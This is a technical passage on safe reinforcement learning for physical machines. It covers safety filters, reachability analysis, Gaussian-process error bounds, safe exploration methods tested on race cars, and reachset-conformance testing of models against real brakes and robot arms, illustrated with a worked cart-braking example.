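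This flexibility requires equations of motion, a disturbance bound and an optimisation at every step. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the computing load as substantial and unpredictable, which is a problem for a controller with a fixed deadline. According to Krasowski and colleagues, for fast machines, versions that allow for disturbances often work only with linear models. They also know of no straightforward way to include moving obstacles and preserve the induction proof, because a safe place to end the plan may not stay safe.

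*Reachability analysis* calculates which states the machine can reach. Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability divides the state space into a fine grid and works backwards from failure, assuming the worst disturbance at every moment. It can find the largest invariant set, even if its shape is complicated, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, four variables need 100 million grid points, and the ten variables of a typical quadrotor model need 10²⁰. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four variables, while others put it at six.

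The other form works forwards with sets of states. Suppose the cart's sensors are accurate to within 2 cm and 0.05 m/s. The filter must then certify every combination in that range, including a cart that is 0.58 m away and moving at 2.05 m/s, so the gentlest acceptable braking rises from 1.9 to about 2.9 m/s². For most ways of representing the sets, the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. But the sets must have simple shapes that enclose every possible outcome, so they can include states the machine would never reach. The filter then rejects some safe actions.

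### Comparing filters on the same tasks

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on their simulated pendulum, which has two state variables, and their simulated quadrotor, which has six and moves in a vertical plane. They added random disturbances within known bounds to the quadrotor. All the filters used the same invariant set, so differences in the results came from how each filter changed the actions. The team trained all five learning algorithms with each filter, using ten random seeds for each combination.

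No filtered controller violated the safety limits in training or in 30 test episodes afterwards. Without a filter, the three algorithms with continuous actions had average violation rates of 94% to 96% in the quadrotor tests. An unfiltered version of the PPO algorithm that chose from a fixed list of actions had no violations in these tests, like the filtered controllers, but no proof rules out violations in later episodes.

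Replacement earned the most reward on average, but with the algorithm TD3, masking earned more than any version of replacement or projection. Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection mainly to designers who already have a barrier function or predictive controller.

The *intervention rate*, the share of steps at which the filter changes the policy's action, also differed widely. The team tried subtracting a constant penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervened. The table gives the intervention rates of the trained quadrotor controllers without and with this penalty. It omits masking because the benchmark measured something different for that method.

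| Learning algorithm | Projection | Random replacement | Backup replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | 47% → 44% | 23% → 10% | 27% → 8% |
| PPO, fixed list of actions | 46% → 2% | 2% → 0% | 41% → 1% |
| TD3 | 26% → 26% | 12% → 13% | 5% → 5% |
| SAC | 52% → 49% | 5% → 5% | 17% → 4% |

The penalty gave the best average reward but did not help every combination. For PPO with continuous actions, it improved the reward with random replacement but slightly reduced it with backup replacement.

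A suitable penalty can also be hard to find. Thumm and colleagues tested several penalties on a simulated robot that had to reach buttons while avoiding obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect on how often the filter intervened. At 0.1, the policy learned to avoid interventions above all else and performed much worse. The team instead checked each longer action in advance and replaced any that could trigger an emergency stop. Frequent stops do not invalidate the safety proof, but they can be uncomfortable for people nearby, strain the hardware and take time to recover from.

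Designers must also choose which action to record in the training data when the filter intervenes. Koenighofer and colleagues advise linking the reward to the action that the machine executed. In the benchmark, doing this raised the intervention rate of PPO with random replacement from 23% to 86% with continuous actions, and from 2% to 82% with a fixed list. PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by its current policy, but the filter chose the substituted ones. With TD3, which can learn from actions chosen in other ways, the same change reduced the intervention rate from 12% to 7%.

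### Certifying a ten-dimensional quadrotor

The benchmark's quadrotor had only six state variables, and Krasowski and colleagues say that converting the invariant set into the form their filters use takes too much computation for larger systems. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* presents PS2-RL, which avoids computing the whole set. The designer proves safety only for a small region around a steady condition, such as driving straight along a lane. Reinforcement learning then trains a backup policy to return to that region quickly without leaving the safe set.

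At each step, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state and calculates how a small change in the action would affect the recovery. It then applies a barrier condition at a series of points along the simulated path. The backup policy is a neural network, but nobody has to prove that it can recover from every state, because the simulation shows where it cannot and the filter keeps the machine out of those states. A worse backup policy therefore restricts the machine more and lowers its performance, but does not make it less safe.

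The quadrotor stayed safe in all 10,000 test episodes, although the loop it was meant to follow rose above a 3 m ceiling it was not allowed to cross. The learned backup could recover from 69% of the relevant states near the ceiling, compared with 36% for a hand-designed one. It also cut the average position error from 1.34 to 0.59 m. Training the main policy took almost 13 hours on one graphics processor. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds, or 0.82 with two side walls added.

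When the filter was removed after training, no episodes were safe. The policy had learned to rely on it, so an operator could not safely switch it off. Adding the filter only after training kept every episode safe but made tracking 41% to 45% worse.

These tests were all in simulation. The paper leaves uncertain dynamics, limits that depend on cameras or other sensors, and hardware trials to future work. The guarantee also requires the controller to act fast enough that checks at separate moments cover the time between them. This matters in practice because a competing backup-based filter in the same study kept only 97.8% of episodes safe with the simpler unicycle when it acted at fixed intervals.

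### Whether filtering limits what a policy can learn

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a filter need not permanently limit performance. Many researchers have assumed that it does, because it prevents the policy from trying some actions. The proof considers a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action could take the machine out of the largest possible invariant set. It treats the filter as part of the environment, so every action the policy chooses has a safe result.

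With a perfect filter, the best achievable reward equals that of the best safe policy. It is at least as high because a policy that is already safe never triggers the filter and so earns the same reward with or without it. It cannot be higher because the machine executes only safe actions, whatever the policy proposes. A standard algorithm that learns the best policy in the filtered environment has therefore also found the best safe behaviour, provided the same filter stays in place after training.

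The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in the invariant set and that the dynamics and rewards do not change over time. Most practical filters are more cautious than a perfect one. If the cart's filter is designed for weaker brakes than the cart has, the cart will slow down earlier than necessary, and training cannot recover the lost time. PS2-RL has a correspondingly weaker theorem, which guarantees the best result only among the policies that its backup can certify.

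The result concerns what learning converges to, not how long it takes, so it is consistent with the differences between filters in the Krasowski benchmark. It does not cover a filter added after training. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of adding the filter only after training, using a simulated car rewarded for circling quickly. The average return was 19.2 when the policy trained with the filter's effects and 9.0 when it trained without them.

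Oh and colleagues tested their theory on two simulated driving tasks, with five random seeds for each. One of their filters simulated a learned fallback policy until the car reached a safe stop. This filter prevented every violation during training, and the final rewards were at least as high as without a filter. Learning was also faster on one task, where the reward encouraged the car to go fast near a wall and unfiltered training wasted many trials on crashes.

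### Learned filters

A designer who has no usable equations, or too many variables for the methods above, can train a neural network to judge which actions are safe. This extends filters to much more complex machines, but it leaves the induction proof incomplete, because the proof requires certainty that every accepted action keeps the machine in the invariant set. If the network is wrong about a single reachable state, it can let the machine leave that set.

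Oh and colleagues tested two filters, each with a learned fallback policy. The first simulated the fallback before accepting an action, and had no violations. The second relied on a network's estimate of whether the state was safe, and had some violations, though fewer than training without a filter. A learned fallback can therefore be compatible with a proof if a reliable model checks it each time, but replacing that check with a learned estimate loses the guarantee.

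Learned filters can still be useful in states the proof doesn't cover. If the cart had accelerated as the policy first proposed, it would now be 0.395 m from the obstacle and moving at 2.1 m/s. No action would prevent a collision, so the set of safe actions would be empty and projection would have no solution. Full braking would still reduce the impact speed to about 1.1 m/s.

Zhang and colleagues designed FAITH for both situations. It trains one network to predict $Q(s,a)$, the worst harm that will follow from action $a$ in state $s$ if the machine then behaves as safely as possible. Positive values mean a violation. A second network acts as the filter and learns to change the proposed action $a_0$ into an action $a$ that minimises

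$$\|a-a_0\|^2+\lambda\,\max\{Q(s,a)+\delta,\;0\}$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin and $\lambda$ is a weight that increases during training. If the proposed action is safe, both terms are smallest when the filter leaves it alone. If no action is safe, the second term stays positive and a large $\lambda$ pushes the filter towards the action with the least predicted harm. The controller does not have to detect that it has entered an emergency or switch to a separate program.

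The main test of FAITH used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to stay out of an area representing a person. When the robot started at rest and walked on command, 99.95% of 4,096 runs with FAITH were safe, and the robot kept 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. Two barrier filters based on a simplified model were equally safe but reduced the reward more. When the robot was pushed at the start, 85.5% of runs were safe with FAITH, compared with 21.5% without a filter and 84.5% with the best barrier filter. After a hard push, the robot with FAITH gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area. The study did not count falling as a violation. It measured how far the robot entered the area but did not measure how badly a person would be hurt.

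Zhang and colleagues state that FAITH has no formal safety guarantee. The networks contain errors, and the training method gives less weight to harm further in the future. Any finite $\lambda$ also allows the filter to accept some predicted harm to stay close to the policy's action. With $\lambda$ limited to a quarter of its usual maximum, almost no runs of the simulated point mass were safe, though half the maximum was nearly enough.

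In some cases, designers can recover a guarantee by training a filter first and then proving that it is safe. Yin and colleagues structure their filter as a small optimisation problem instead of an ordinary neural network, and use reinforcement learning to find its coefficients. They then calculate whether there is any safe starting state and requested action for which the filter's output would lead outside the safe set. If there is none, the induction proof applies.

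This certificate covers only machines with linear dynamics and no disturbances. The filter learns without a model, but the search for a counterexample uses the exact matrices that describe the machine's motion, so the designer still has to know them. The search is also a type of optimisation problem that can be very hard to solve. The certificate assumes that the filter solves its own small problem completely at every step. In practice, Yin and colleagues found that about ten rounds of calculation worked well enough, but the certificate does not cover this faster version of the filter.

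## What must be known before a machine learns by trial

Most of the filters described so far rely on a model built before the machine moves. If nobody knows how the machine responds or what its limits are, it has to learn by acting, and even its first actions can cause damage. Some algorithms can learn this way with a safety proof, but they need other knowledge in place of the model. This usually includes a *seed safe set*, a set of states and actions known to be safe before learning starts.

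Suppose the cart from the previous section moves to a building with a different floor, and nobody knows how well it brakes there. Its top speed is 2.4 m/s, and it must be able to stop within 0.6 m. Operators have driven it at 1 m/s for months without trouble, so that speed is the seed, and driving any faster would be an experiment.

### Starting from behaviour known to be safe

Shi and colleagues designed LSVI-NEW, the algorithm mentioned earlier that is safe at every step with probability $1-p$. It knows the reward for each action but has to learn the safety costs and the probabilities of the possible next states. It starts by repeating the seed behaviour for a number of episodes. After that, it goes through the same steps before each new episode:

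1. It estimates the safety cost of every transition from the noisy measurements so far, and adds an allowance for uncertainty:

$$\tilde c(s,a,s')=\hat c(s,a,s')+\beta\,u(s,a,s')$$

Here $\hat c$ is the estimated cost of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ with action $a$, and $u$ is larger when the data are less informative about that transition. The factor $\beta$ is large enough that the true cost is very likely below $\tilde c$.

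2. It works backwards from the last step of the episode. An action counts as safe only if $\tilde c$ is within the limit for every possible next state, and each of those states has a safe action of its own.

3. It estimates the future reward of each safe action, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and chooses the action with the highest total.

If the limit is 0.5, an action with an estimated cost of 0.40 and an allowance of 0.15 is forbidden because the total is 0.55. If more data reduce the allowance to 0.08, the total falls to 0.48 and the action is permitted.

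The allowance can shrink before the machine has tried the action because the algorithm assumes that the cost is a weighted sum of known features, with only the weights unknown. If the features were speed and load, slow trials with different loads would help determine both weights, and so help predict the cost of driving fast with a heavy load. But the designer has to choose the right features. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a model that includes speed but not its square would be wrong, and the proof would not apply.

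The algorithm must also start with a list of the states that can follow each action, though it need not know how likely they are. Shi and colleagues explain that if the list includes an unsafe state that never follows an action, the algorithm may never try that action, even if it is the best one. They add that if the list omits an unsafe state that can follow, the machine may enter that state.

The seed's safety margin matters too. Shi and colleagues prove that any safe algorithm must lose at least a certain amount of total reward while learning, compared with the best safe policy. One term in this minimum loss is proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is roughly the gap between the seed's safety cost and the highest permitted cost, so halving the gap quadruples the term. A seed that only just meets the requirement leaves little room to experiment, so a slow, cautious controller may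 be a better starting point than a fast one. The guarantee on reward also assumes, among other things, that intermediate options exist between the seed action and any other, as they can for a motor with adjustable power but not for a valve that is either open or shut.

### Why a learner without a seed breaks the limit

SUCBVI, the algorithm by Xiong and colleagues, needs neither safe actions nor a list of possible next states. It assumes only that some safe policy exists. At first it treats every state as safe and every action as harmless. Each time it sees a new next state, it adds that state to its record $\Delta_h(s,a)$ of what can follow action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. It then uses this record to recalculate $U_h$, the states that are potentially unsafe at step $h$, by the backward method described earlier:

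$$U_h=U_{h+1}\cup\{s:\Delta_h(s,a)\cap U_{h+1}\neq\emptyset\ \text{for every action } a\}$$

The record starts empty, so the machine discovers dangers by encountering them. In a state that seems to have no safe action, SUCBVI takes the action with the highest expected reward, regardless of safety. A physical machine should instead take whatever action limits the damage.

With $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and $T$ steps altogether, the sum of all the amounts by which the costs exceed the limit is, with high probability, at most about

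$$\sqrt{ST}+S^2AH^2$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The second term comes from surprises. The learner can discover a new next state in at most $S^2AH$ episodes, and each of those episodes can add at most $H$ to the total. With 100 states, 5 actions and 50 steps per episode, this term is 125 million. Since one step adds at most 1, the bound says nothing useful about the first 125 million steps, which take about a month at 50 decisions a second. Actual violations may be far fewer, but the theorem does not promise this.

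The first term comes from measurement noise. If a state's cost exceeds the limit by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the learner needs roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ noisy measurements to notice. Each visit adds $\varepsilon$ to the total, so the state contributes about $1/\varepsilon$ before the learner starts avoiding it. The worst case is a run of $T$ steps that is just long enough to test all $S$ states this way. Then $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{S/T}$, and the total is about $S/\varepsilon=\sqrt{ST}$. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by a clear margin, this term stops growing with time but stays above zero.

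A better algorithm cannot avoid this. Xiong and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's expected loss of reward in every environment is at most one twenty-fourth of the maximum possible reward, then its expected violations in some environment are at least proportional to $\sqrt{ST}$. This is because two environments can look identical until the learner tries an action that is safe in one and unsafe in the other. A robot could avoid the problem by standing still, but only if someone already knew that standing still was safe, which would itself count as a seed.

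Wei and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for problems with too many states to list. Their algorithm also starts without known safe actions, and they call violations unavoidable in this setting. They recommend trying apparently risky actions early so that the learner can avoid the bad ones for the rest of the run. This is sensible in a simulator, but on a real machine it concentrates the damage in the first few hours.

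### Gaussian processes and their error bounds

Few real machines have a short list of states or a cost that is linear in known features. A *Gaussian process* is a more flexible way to learn an unknown function from measurements. For every input $x$ it gives an estimate $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is small near past measurements and larger further from them. A formula called the kernel specifies how closely the function's values at neighbouring inputs are related.

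*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) uses Gaussian processes to explore safely. The method starts with a policy known to stabilise the machine in a small region, such as a pendulum close to upright. It also needs a Lyapunov function, which, like energy, decreases as the machine settles. If this function decreases everywhere inside one of its contour lines, even under the worst dynamics within the Gaussian process's error bounds, a machine that starts inside that line cannot cross it. The algorithm tries the most informative actions that keep the machine inside, updates its model, and looks for a policy with a larger region. As long as the error bounds are valid, the policy stabilises the machine from every state in the calculated region.

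The method checks the Lyapunov condition on a grid of states, which takes a lot of computation for complex machines. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also relies on someone resetting the machine by hand after every time step.

Proofs of this kind need error bounds that hold everywhere at once:

$$|f(x)-\mu(x)|\le\beta\,\sigma(x)\quad\text{for every } x,\qquad \beta=B+R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma+1+\ln(1/\delta)\right)}$$

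$f$ is the true function, $R$ describes the size of the measurement noise, $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of error, and $\gamma$ measures how much the data could have revealed. $B$ is an upper bound on the function's *RKHS norm*, a measure of its size and roughness relative to the chosen kernel. The engineer has to supply $B$ before the machine starts. If the true norm is 5 and the engineer assumes 2, the interval is too narrow by three standard deviations on each side.

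The probability in this guarantee refers only to the measurement noise, because the machine's true behaviour is fixed. The 1% chance of failure allowed by a 99% guarantee therefore covers unlucky noise, not a badly chosen $B$. If $B$ is too small for a machine, the guarantee does not apply to that machine.

### What happens when engineers guess the bound

Engineers often use Gaussian processes to tune a few controller settings on a real robot. SafeOpt, a widely used algorithm for this, starts from settings known to be safe and tries new ones only if the error bounds indicate that they are safe too. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theoretical $\beta$ in these bounds with a rule of thumb, which invalidates the safety proof. Practitioners did this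 because the usual theoretical values can be so cautious that the algorithm never tries anything new.

Fiedler and colleagues largely solve this part of the problem by using tighter formulas for $\beta$, which often give intervals only slightly wider than the rules of thumb. But the formulas still contain the norm, and the researchers found it very difficult to derive a bound on it from what an engineer can reasonably know. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that too high a bound makes the algorithm overly cautious, while too low a bound can lead to unsafe trials. A follow-up to the SafeOpt study, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), reports that invalid norm bounds caused significant safety violations in numerical experiments. It concludes that no one can currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice if their safety depends on such a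 bound.

Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative called LoSBO, whose safety depends on a limit on the measurement error and on a *Lipschitz constant*, the fastest rate at which the function can change. For the cart, the unknown function is the stopping distance at each speed. Suppose that the engineer assumes it rises by at most 0.6 m for each extra metre per second, and that measurements are accurate to 2 cm. If the cart stops in 0.125 m from 1 m/s, the true distance is at most 0.145 m, which leaves 0.455 m to spare. The next trial can therefore be faster by

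$$\frac{0.455}{0.6}\approx 0.76\ \text{m/s}$$

If the brakes still deliver 4 m/s², later trials can go up to about 2.08 and then 2.15 m/s, close to the true limit of 2.19 m/s, and every trial is safe. But if the engineer had assumed a constant of 0.3, the first calculation would have allowed the top speed of 2.4 m/s, at which the cart needs 0.72 m to stop.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the Lipschitz constant can be as hard to establish as the norm. It instead estimates the norm from data, deliberately erring on the high side, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. The Lipschitz constant still seems easier to defend in a safety review, because an engineer can relate it to brakes, tyres and floors, and a reviewer can challenge the figure. The norm has no such physical meaning. Measurements alone cannot establish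 either value, because a function can change sharply between two tested points, for instance at the speed where the tyres begin to slide.

### Learning on a real race car

Two methods from 2026 learn a model of the whole machine and have been tried on hardware. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents SBSRL, which draws many possible versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process. Before each episode, it looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected safety cost is within a slightly tightened limit in every version. The policy must also visit situations where the model is uncertain enough to learn something. When no safe policy meets that requirement, learning stops.

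The proof works if at least one sampled version is close to the real machine, which can take an enormous number of samples. The required number is at least

$$\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\left(1-e^{-nB^2/2}\right)}$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables and $B$ is again the assumed norm bound. With six variables, $\delta=0.01$ and $B=2$, this is about 750,000. With $B=3$, it is more than two trillion. Vignola and colleagues call their requirement a conservative worst case and found that far fewer samples gave safe policies in practice, but the theorem does not cover those smaller numbers.

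For the hardware test, the team replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble, a group of neural networks whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. They first trained the model on recorded drives of a real remote-controlled race car. The car, making 60 decisions a second, then had to reach a goal behind an obstacle made of tyres. In three repetitions, SBSRL improved on the initial policy and kept the safety cost within its limit throughout. This cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so the car may have touched the tyres without exceeding the limit. A version that used only the ensemble's average prediction had higher costs.

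Wendl and colleagues use a *policy prior*, an existing policy that is cautious but performs poorly. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the new policy drive while

$$C_t+\gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t)<d$$

where $C_t$ is the safety cost so far, $d$ is the budget for the episode, and $Q$ is a pessimistic prediction of the remaining cost if the car takes the proposed action and the prior then takes over. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, SOOPER allows an action whose discounted predicted cost is 5. If the prediction is 7, the prior takes over. The new policy practises in a learned simulation in which an episode ends as soon as the prior would have to intervene, and it receives only the reward that the prior could be expected to earn from there. This encourages the policy to find safe ways of doing better.

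SOOPER's prior for the race car came from a physics-based simulator. Training on the real car, which had to avoid three tyres, roughly doubled the prior's reward, and the team reports that the car met the safety constraint throughout. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The two race-car studies share several authors and use similar cars, so neither independently confirms the other.

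Both guarantees limit the expected safety cost of an episode, so an individual crash is still possible. They hold with high probability in every episode of training, which is much stronger than a guarantee about only the final policy. Both assume a known norm bound and an initial policy that is safe under every version of the dynamics considered plausible at the start. SOOPER's proof also requires known Lipschitz constants. Nobody has proved that the neural networks on the cars meet these conditions. Both papers leave guarantees for individual states, and learning without resets between episodes, to future work.

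Designers can get a guarantee closer to the per-step requirement if they supply more knowledge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) limits the probability that a run contains any violation. Like some of the filters described earlier, its method checks each action against a backup controller, but it uses a Gaussian process to predict whether the machine would very probably stay safe and return to an invariant set within a fixed number of steps. Adding up the permitted risks gives a bound for the whole run. Although the method treats the dynamics as unknown, the designer must provide the backup controller and the invariant set in advance, which in practice requires a trustworthy model of at least the region around a resting position. The guarantee also applies only once the Gaussian process is properly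 calibrated, and the tests were in simulation.

### Adjusting two numbers on the machine

Another option is to learn almost everything from recorded data, where mistakes cannot hurt anyone, and leave very little to learn on the machine. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Provably Lifetime Safe RL, or PLS. It trains a policy that takes two targets as inputs, the total reward and the total safety cost to aim for in an episode. After training, the policy network stays fixed.

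The policy does not always hit its targets. In one simulated task, a four-legged robot moving in a circle, a policy of this type averaged 2.23 times the cost limit when its cost target was set exactly at that limit. PLS therefore tests different pairs of targets on the machine. It starts with a pair known to be safe and uses Gaussian processes to decide which others to try, much as SafeOpt does. In the same task, the policy with its final choice of targets averaged 0.77 times the limit. Of the seven methods compared, only PLS kept its average cost within the limit on all nine simulated tasks.

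Searching over two numbers takes far fewer trials than training a whole policy, but it still requires prior knowledge. Wachi and colleagues suggest choosing low targets to get the safe starting pair. However, their results show that the actual cost can be well above the target, so someone has to check the first pair by other means. They also acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may occur, because the Gaussian process cannot always be made accurate. As with the race cars, the guarantee covers expected cost.

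### Learning on the machine or freezing the policy

An engineer who freezes a policy before use can test exactly the policy that will run. If learning continues, every update produces an untested policy, so the safety case depends on a proof that covers future policies. For the methods in this section, that proof depends on constants that are hard to verify. Freezing the policy is usually the better choice when a single violation could injure someone.

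Freezing also has drawbacks, because the policy cannot correct for errors in the simulator or adapt as the brakes wear or the load changes. SOOPER's doubled reward shows how much a simulation-trained policy can still improve. The operator can get part of that gain without learning in service by recording data from the frozen policy, retraining it offline, and testing the new version before installing it. Improvement is slower this way, but a person can examine each version before it controls the machine.

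Learning on the machine is easier to justify when violations do little damage, as for a small car on a closed track with tyres as obstacles. It can also be justified behind a filter with a hard guarantee, provided the filter's dynamics model covers everything the real machine does and the filter stays fixed while the policy learns.

The engineer can also combine the two by letting the machine learn on a closed site and freezing the result before it works near people. SBSRL stops when no safe policy would yield enough new information, which is a natural point to make the change. For the cart, the engineer could run the braking trials in an empty hall, set the speed limit somewhat below the highest speed tested, and repeat the trials whenever the floor, the load or the brakes change.

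## Checking the model against the machine and its surroundings

Suppose that nobody repeats those trials. The cart is back in its earlier position, moving at 2 m/s towards an obstacle 0.6 m away, and its filter still assumes brakes that deliver 4 m/s². On the new floor they deliver only 3 m/s². As before, the projection filter replaces the proposed acceleration with braking at about 1.9 m/s². The brakes can manage that, so after 0.1 s the cart is 0.41 m from the obstacle and moving at 1.81 m/s, as predicted. The filter then commands full braking, which also passes its check. But the cart slows less than the model predicts and hits the obstacle at

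$$\sqrt{1.81^2-2\times 3\times 0.41}\approx 0.9\ \text{m/s}$$

The proof is correct, but it applies to a cart with stronger brakes. At 3 m/s², stopping from 2 m/s takes 0.67 m, so the collision was already unavoidable when the filter made its first check. The filter also made the crash slightly worse, because full braking from the start would have cut the impact speed to about 0.6 m/s.

A filter designed for 3 m/s² would accept the proposed acceleration only with at least 0.205 + 2.1²/(2 × 3) ≈ 0.94 m of room, instead of 0.76 m. It would also have prevented the cart from reaching 2 m/s so close to the obstacle.

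Unlike a rare random fault, an error like this will make every cart with the same filter fail on the same floor whenever it has to stop in the shortest distance the filter allows.

### How a conformance test works

A designer can avoid relying on a single braking figure by using a conformant model, one whose predicted range contains everything the machine does. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, describe conformance as both necessary and sufficient for carrying a safety result over from the model to the machine. For the cart, a test could go as follows:

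1. The engineer writes down the basic model, in which the cart decelerates exactly as commanded, up to 4 m/s².
2. The engineer adds an unknown error $w$ to the deceleration and assumes a bound $|w|\le W$, starting with a small value such as 0.2 m/s².
3. The cart makes a series of stops on different floors while a logger records the commands, speeds and positions.
4. For each stop, a program calculates the range of speeds and positions that the model allows at every moment, and checks whether the recorded values lie inside it.
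5. If the weakest stop achieved only 3.2 m/s², the engineer widens $W$ to 0.8, which is just enough to include it.
6. The engineer checks the new range against fresh recordings, then repeats the safety proof with the wider bound.

Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, write the condition in step 4 as

$$y_m(t)\in \mathcal{R}^{(m)}(t)\quad\text{for every run } m \text{ and every time } t$$

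where $y_m(t)$ is the measurement and $\mathcal{R}^{(m)}(t)$ is the range that the model predicts for the same commands and starting state. The condition concerns only measured quantities, so the inside of the model can be much simpler than the machine. This is enough for a claim such as "the arm never enters this area", but a claim about the order of events needs a stricter match between model and machine.

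Programs search for the smallest ranges that still contain all the data, to keep the filter from being needlessly cautious. One unusual recording can widen these ranges considerably, which tempts engineers to discard it. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work on robot arms in which researchers excluded outliers. In a safety test, the outlier may be the most important recording, so an engineer should remove it only after showing that the sensor was at fault.

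The calculation of the range can also hide an error. Many programs compute a range somewhat larger than the model implies, and the recordings may fit only because of that extra margin. Lützow and Althoff point out that the safety result carries over only if the later proof uses the same calculation or a more cautious one. An engineer who switches to a more precise program therefore has to repeat the conformance test.

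### What a passed test guarantees

No test can record everything a machine might do. As Lützow and Althoff acknowledge, engineers can check that a model conforms to the machine on a finite set of samples, but they cannot prove that it conforms in general.

In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) tested a car brake in eight runs. In each run, they conditioned the brake with 20 gentler applications and then recorded 1.5 s of hard braking from 100 km/h. They varied the temperature, sprayed the brake with water in two runs, and let it corrode for several days before another run. No single version of an ordinary model predicted the pressure and torque accurately in all these conditions.

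The team then added six error terms to the model and used six of the runs to find the smallest bounds that fitted. The predicted ranges contained all six runs and the two that the team had held back. But the two held-back runs were a fairly easy test, because both were dry and free of corrosion. The team had used all the wet and corroded runs to set the bounds.

The team also derived a formula for how often a new run should stay within the predicted range. If engineers fit $p$ bounds to $n$ runs, the probability is on average at least

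$$1-\frac{p}{n+1}$$

With six bounds and six runs, this is 1/7, or about 14%. Reaching 99% would take 599 runs, and 99.9% would take 5,999. Lützow and colleagues say that their eight runs are enough to demonstrate the method but a useful guarantee would need many more.

Even 599 runs would support the formula only for new runs from the same mix of conditions. All eight runs used the same commanded pressure, so they provide no guarantee for gentle or pulsed braking. They also used one brake disc and one set of pads.

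A hard guarantee can depend on statistical evidence, because the recordings may show only that the model's predicted range contains the real motion in 99% of stops. The proof does not cover the other 1%, but those stops need not end in a crash, because the machine can leave the predicted range without leaving the safe set.

A software change can invalidate a model as easily as a mechanical change can. When Lützow and colleagues doubled one setting in the pressure controller, the brake responded faster, and its response left the predicted range for part of the next run. They updated the bounds without starting again by combining new recordings with a chosen share of the old bounds, in this case 99%. This widened one bound from 1.30 to 1.71 and another from 0.27 to 0.73. If engineers have changed a machine but not yet tested it, they can widen the bounds by judgement, but they have no statistical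 guarantee until they collect new data.

Engineers can also test the parts of a machine separately. Lützow and colleagues fitted one model to a brake's hydraulic unit and another to the friction between pad and disc, and proved that connecting two conformant models gives a conformant model of the whole. New pads would then require only new friction tests. The combined model predicted wider ranges than one fitted to the whole brake, so a filter based on it would have to be more cautious.

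### Contact, load, wear and weather

Contact is hard to model because forces change abruptly when a robot touches something. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) made two small robot arms press down on a wooden board at 0.1 to 0.25 m/s. They fitted a model to ten recordings of the first arm at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s. The model's range also contained the recordings at the three speeds they tested in between.

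The model failed at 0.25 m/s because the impact tilted the robot's mounting, an effect that had barely mattered at lower speeds. This speed was outside the arm's normal working range, but a control fault or a badly chosen command could produce it. The experiment gives more support for using such a model between tested speeds than beyond them, although a machine can also behave unexpectedly between them, for example if it vibrates strongly at one speed.

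Adding a single recording at 0.25 m/s was enough for the range to contain the other runs at that speed, but it also increased the model's allowance for error in the contact force from about 154 to 240 newtons. The wider allowance makes it much harder to prove that the robot stays below the 300-newton force limit, even when it moves slowly. A designer may do better to prohibit the higher speed and keep the model with the smaller allowance.

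Tang and Althoff also extended the original model to the second arm using one recording of that arm moving at 0.2 m/s. The new range contained most of the arm's movements, but at 0.1 m/s some positions fell outside it by less than 0.2 mm for about 0.05 s. This error hardly matters in practice, but it shows that a model fitted to one robot needs checking on every other robot that will use it.

The effect of a load is easier to calculate. A 100 kg cart whose brakes exert 400 newtons decelerates at 4 m/s². With 33 kg of cargo, the same force gives only 3 m/s², the deceleration that led to the crash above. The designer can certify the cart for its heaviest permitted load, or weigh the cargo and set the speed limit accordingly. Weighing the cargo lets a lightly loaded cart go faster, but the proof then also depends on the scale.

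Wear changes the machine gradually, so recordings made with new brake pads do not represent the same brakes a year later, and the formula for new runs no longer applies. An engineer can run the tests with pads worn to the replacement limit and make timely replacement a condition of the guarantee. If new pads need time to reach full strength, the tests have to cover new pads as well as worn ones.

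The designer has to decide which weather conditions to allow. Certifying an outdoor robot for ice may make it too slow to be useful in summer. Certifying it only for dry ground and stopping it in rain gives better performance, but this is safe only if something detects the rain before the robot has to brake.

### People and other vehicles

The model also has to describe everyone who might get in the way. In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) considers this harder than modelling the vehicle itself. Engineers can often build a conformant model of their own vehicle from recordings, but they do not know what other road users will do next, and they may have only a few recorded journeys from which to model all cars.

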